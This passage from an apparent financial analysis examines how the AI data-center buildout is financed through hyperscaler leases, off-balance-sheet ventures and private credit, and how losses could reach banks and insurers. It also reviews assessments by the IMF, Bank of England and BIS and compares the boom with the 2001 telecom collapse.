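Moody's counted $662 billion of these future leases at the five hyperscalers in early 2026, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). That equaled 113% of the companies' debt as Moody's measures it, so adding the leases would more than double the total. The leases are binding even before the buildings are finished, though a company may be able to leave if the developer misses its deadlines.

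Hyperscalers also have data centers built through separate entities. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the arrangement. Investors put equity into a new company, which borrows from private lenders and builds or buys a data center. The hyperscaler usually owns a minority stake, agrees to rent the data center for years and may guarantee part of its value. The hyperscaler's rent pays the interest on the debt. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's payments support the debt, but most of it stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

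Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, for example, belongs to a joint venture owned 80% by funds that Blue Owl manages and 20% by Meta. The venture's $27 billion of bonds mature over more than two decades, but Meta's initial leases run for only four years, with options to renew. Investors would be unlikely to lend for that long against four years of rent, so Meta promised to cover part of any fall in the campus's value if it leaves. Shaping Tomorrow puts that guarantee at $28 billion and reports that Meta records no liability for it.

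If Meta left when the venture still owed $25 billion and the campus was worth only $12 billion, Meta would, in simplified terms, pay the missing $13 billion and the bondholders would get their money back. If the campus were worth $25 billion or more, Meta would pay nothing. The guarantee protects Hyperion's bondholders but costs Meta money at a bad time, since Meta is most likely to leave when it needs less computing power and other companies don't want the campus either.

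Short leases let Meta stop paying rent if its needs change, but the guarantee offsets much of that benefit. It makes sense for Meta's lenders to count the guarantee as a possible debt that is larger when data centers are losing value, rather than as zero or the full $28 billion.

Off-balance-sheet financing also makes AI spending look smaller than it is. Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom* estimates that including it raises the cost of the 2026 buildout by about a fifth, to $786 billion. This single researcher's estimate suggests that the companies' reported capex omits roughly $130 billion of construction.

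The broadest total, from the Bank of England, puts the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. According to Faisal, it covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and includes leases, purchase contracts and guarantees. The total isn't an estimate of losses, since most guarantees may never cost anything. A contract to buy electricity is an ordinary business expense when a data center is busy, but becomes a burden if it has no customers.

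### How losses could reach banks and insurers

Early plans for financing data centers relied more on private lenders than on the bond market. In its April stability report, the IMF (2026) showed a July 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate that companies would spend $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028. Hyperscalers' own cash would cover $1.4 trillion, private credit $800 billion and corporate bonds only $200 billion. The bond figure is badly out of date, since the five hyperscalers sold roughly $300 billion of bonds in 2026 alone. The need for private credit may have grown as well.

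Banks have a smaller direct role in private credit, but they lend to the funds that provide it. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, found about $220 billion in bank credit lines to private credit, including money not yet borrowed. Commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. These figures cover all private credit, not just loans for AI.

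A fund that suffers losses on data-center loans may draw on its credit lines just when banks want to lend less. Vamvakidis and Wu describe a similar problem for companies. Many direct-lending funds have promised to lend whenever borrowers ask, and in a crisis many borrowers could ask at once. A fund without enough cash would have to sell assets or refuse new loans, including to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

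Insurers and pension funds usually don't have to repay their customers all at once, so they can wait for bond prices to recover. But Vamvakidis and Wu point out that these institutions have bought more assets that are hard to sell, use more derivatives and increasingly depend on the same asset managers. If prices fall, they may have to pay cash on their derivatives, and several may then sell the same bonds.

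Some banks were already trying to reduce their exposure in November. Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly offering portfolios of AI-related loans to investors, Faisal wrote, and the Spanish bank BBVA was considering a deal to transfer the risk on about €500 million of data-center loans. Such deals make those banks safer but leave the total amount of AI debt unchanged. If the investors borrow from other banks to fund the deals, some of the risk returns to the banking system.

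### The official assessments

In April 2026 the IMF considered how much hyperscalers would have to spend if their equipment wore out sooner than expected. Their accounts implied that property and equipment would last about seven years on average, but chips could become obsolete within two. The ten companies studied had property and equipment worth 46% of their annual revenue. Spreading that cost over seven years uses about 6.6% of revenue each year, while spreading it over three uses 15.3%. The difference of almost 9 percentage points is close to the drop in profit margins that the IMF calculated, which was more than 9 points.

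If the companies borrowed to replace the equipment, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion, and their average CDS price would rise by about 60 basis points. The IMF still called this mainly a business risk, not a first-order threat to financial stability. Its scenario was harsh in assuming that companies would keep borrowing to replace equipment even as their profits fell.

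By October the IMF was more concerned, and named a fall in AI-related asset prices as one of three main risks, along with a sharp rise in government bond yields and cyberattacks. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, the first two could combine, because higher government yields lower both the present value of AI companies' future profits and the value of bonds that investors have pledged as collateral. AI-related asset prices could therefore fall after bad news about government debt, even if AI sales were growing as planned.

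The IMF said that the three risks need not threaten stability unless other weaknesses in the financial system amplify them, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026). It did not conclude that a fall in AI prices would cause a crisis by itself. In the IMF's stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets fell below regulators' capital requirements, up from 18% a year earlier. The test simulated a broad downturn, so it shows how well banks could absorb a severe shock, not how much they would lose on AI. The IMF recommended limits on banks' exposure to AI and private credit.

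The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, focused on links between markets, describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and saying stress was becoming more likely to spread. The Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also thought a severe fall in share prices could make investors who use borrowed money sell government bonds.

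A smaller fall of that kind had just happened. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, Morningstar reported, before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds amplified the moves by reducing their borrowing. But the Bank found only limited effects on other markets and considered UK banks resilient. Alongside the report, it set out changes that would reduce UK lenders' capital requirements by 30 basis points, Faisal wrote, so it evidently didn't expect an imminent banking crisis.

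In March, the BIS warned that data-center financing vehicles could pass on losses if they couldn't refinance their debt, if private lenders withdrew or if hyperscalers had to honor their guarantees. Its later annual report compared the boom with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom bubble, according to the news aggregator AskFuzz. The OECD's 2026 debt report showed that a few hyperscalers account for much of the technology industry's borrowing.

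Faisal reported that the US Federal Reserve also covered AI in its autumn stability report, and that the Fed's market contacts named AI more often than any other risk. The survey measures what worries investors and analysts, not likely losses.

These institutions largely agree on how losses could spread, but none gives a probability. They also have a duty to look for dangers early, so they will often warn of events that never happen. Their most useful work is the information on hidden commitments and links between lenders, which an investor can't easily collect alone.

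### The case for calm

Most of the debt in the headline bond totals belongs to companies that can easily pay the interest. The five hyperscalers paid nearly $6 billion in interest in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to The Culled Criterion. That is about $24 billion a year, or about 3% of the operating cash flow Goldman Sachs expected for 2026.

Their debt is also low compared with their earnings. M&G estimated it at 0.4 to 0.7 times yearly earnings for most hyperscalers, before much of the 2026 borrowing, but earnings have grown as well. Adding the future leases that Moody's counted would raise those ratios to roughly 0.9 to 1.5, still well below the market average of just under three. This calculation is rough because the leases aren't spread evenly among the companies and Moody's defines debt differently. It suggests that the leases add substantially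 to most hyperscalers' debt but don't make them heavily indebted.

The Bank of England's $4 trillion total equals about five years of the companies' operating cash flow, although the total includes SpaceX and the cash flow figure doesn't. The companies won't have to pay it all at once, and some of the contracts cover supplies that their existing businesses need anyway. Even so, they can't count on all their future cash being available to pay bondholders.

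The large cloud companies also have more than $2 trillion of contracted future revenue. This backlog is reassuring when the customers are banks, retailers and governments with money to pay, but much less so when the customer is an AI developer that needs to raise new money every year. If the developer can't raise it, the cloud company could lose the contracted revenue and struggle to repay its own debt. Oracle is the clearest example. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have also sold computing power to AI developers, but a shortfall at OpenAI would hurt them less because they earn much larger profits from other customers.

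PIMCO, which invests in this debt, also stresses that the hyperscalers began the boom with strong balance sheets. The rating agency cited by The DESK expects their cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, but their ratings could be at risk if it doesn't. Most of the companies could manage repayments on their old debt if they stopped building new data centers, though contracts they have already signed would keep spending high for a while.

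Bond prices suggest that investors distinguish between strong and weak borrowers. Faisal reported that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%. Investors had severe doubts about CoreWeave and growing ones about Oracle, but they had not abandoned corporate bonds in general. The average investment-grade spread was still narrow at the end of November, and SpaceX was able to arrange $32 billion of debt for chips that month.

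The distinction could weaken in a crisis. Hyperscaler spreads had already widened by about 30 basis points more than the investment-grade index between April and October, according to The Culled Criterion's summary of the IMF report. Funds that need cash often sell what they can sell easily, which may be Microsoft or Amazon bonds rather than a data-center loan with no buyers. Such sales could lower the prices of safe companies' bonds without making those companies much more likely to default. Investors who didn't need to sell could then buy the bonds cheaply, which would help prices recover.

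### How close is the comparison with telecom in 2001?

The telecom boom shows how quickly a large investment-grade company can fail. In May 2001, the US telephone and internet company WorldCom sold nearly $12 billion of bonds, then a record for a US company. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, and bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. WorldCom had misled lenders by falsifying its accounts to inflate its profits, but many telecom companies failed without such fraud.

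Suppliers helped finance that boom as well. Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, lent money to Winstar, a young network operator, to buy Lucent's products. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent took losses on its loans and lost sales. The IMF describes the same danger in today's circular deals, although many of them use equity, which doesn't have to be repaid. An AI developer financed with equity can survive a bad year more easily than Winstar could, unless it has also made large purchase commitments.

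The biggest difference from the telecom boom is who is borrowing. Many telecom companies borrowed to build networks before they had enough customers, and they had no other profitable business. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already earn large profits from software, advertising, shopping and cloud services, so they could lose money on many data centers and still repay their bonds. CoreWeave and Oracle are more like the telecom companies because they depend more on future AI customers, although Oracle also has a profitable software business.

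PIMCO concludes from telecom and the railroads that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much investment. Internet traffic eventually filled much of the fiber-optic cable laid during the telecom boom, but too late for many of the original lenders. The same could happen with AI if, for example, a company has to repay a loan in 2029 but the enormous demand it forecast doesn't arrive until 2035.

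Data centers may also retain less value than fiber did. Fiber cable can carry traffic for decades, and later owners could increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. AI hardware lasts only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow. If a data-center company fails, its building and power connection may still attract buyers, but a lender relying on the chips has to sell them quickly. Loans mostly repaid within the chips' useful life are therefore much safer than long loans that depend on a new tenant and another round of investment.
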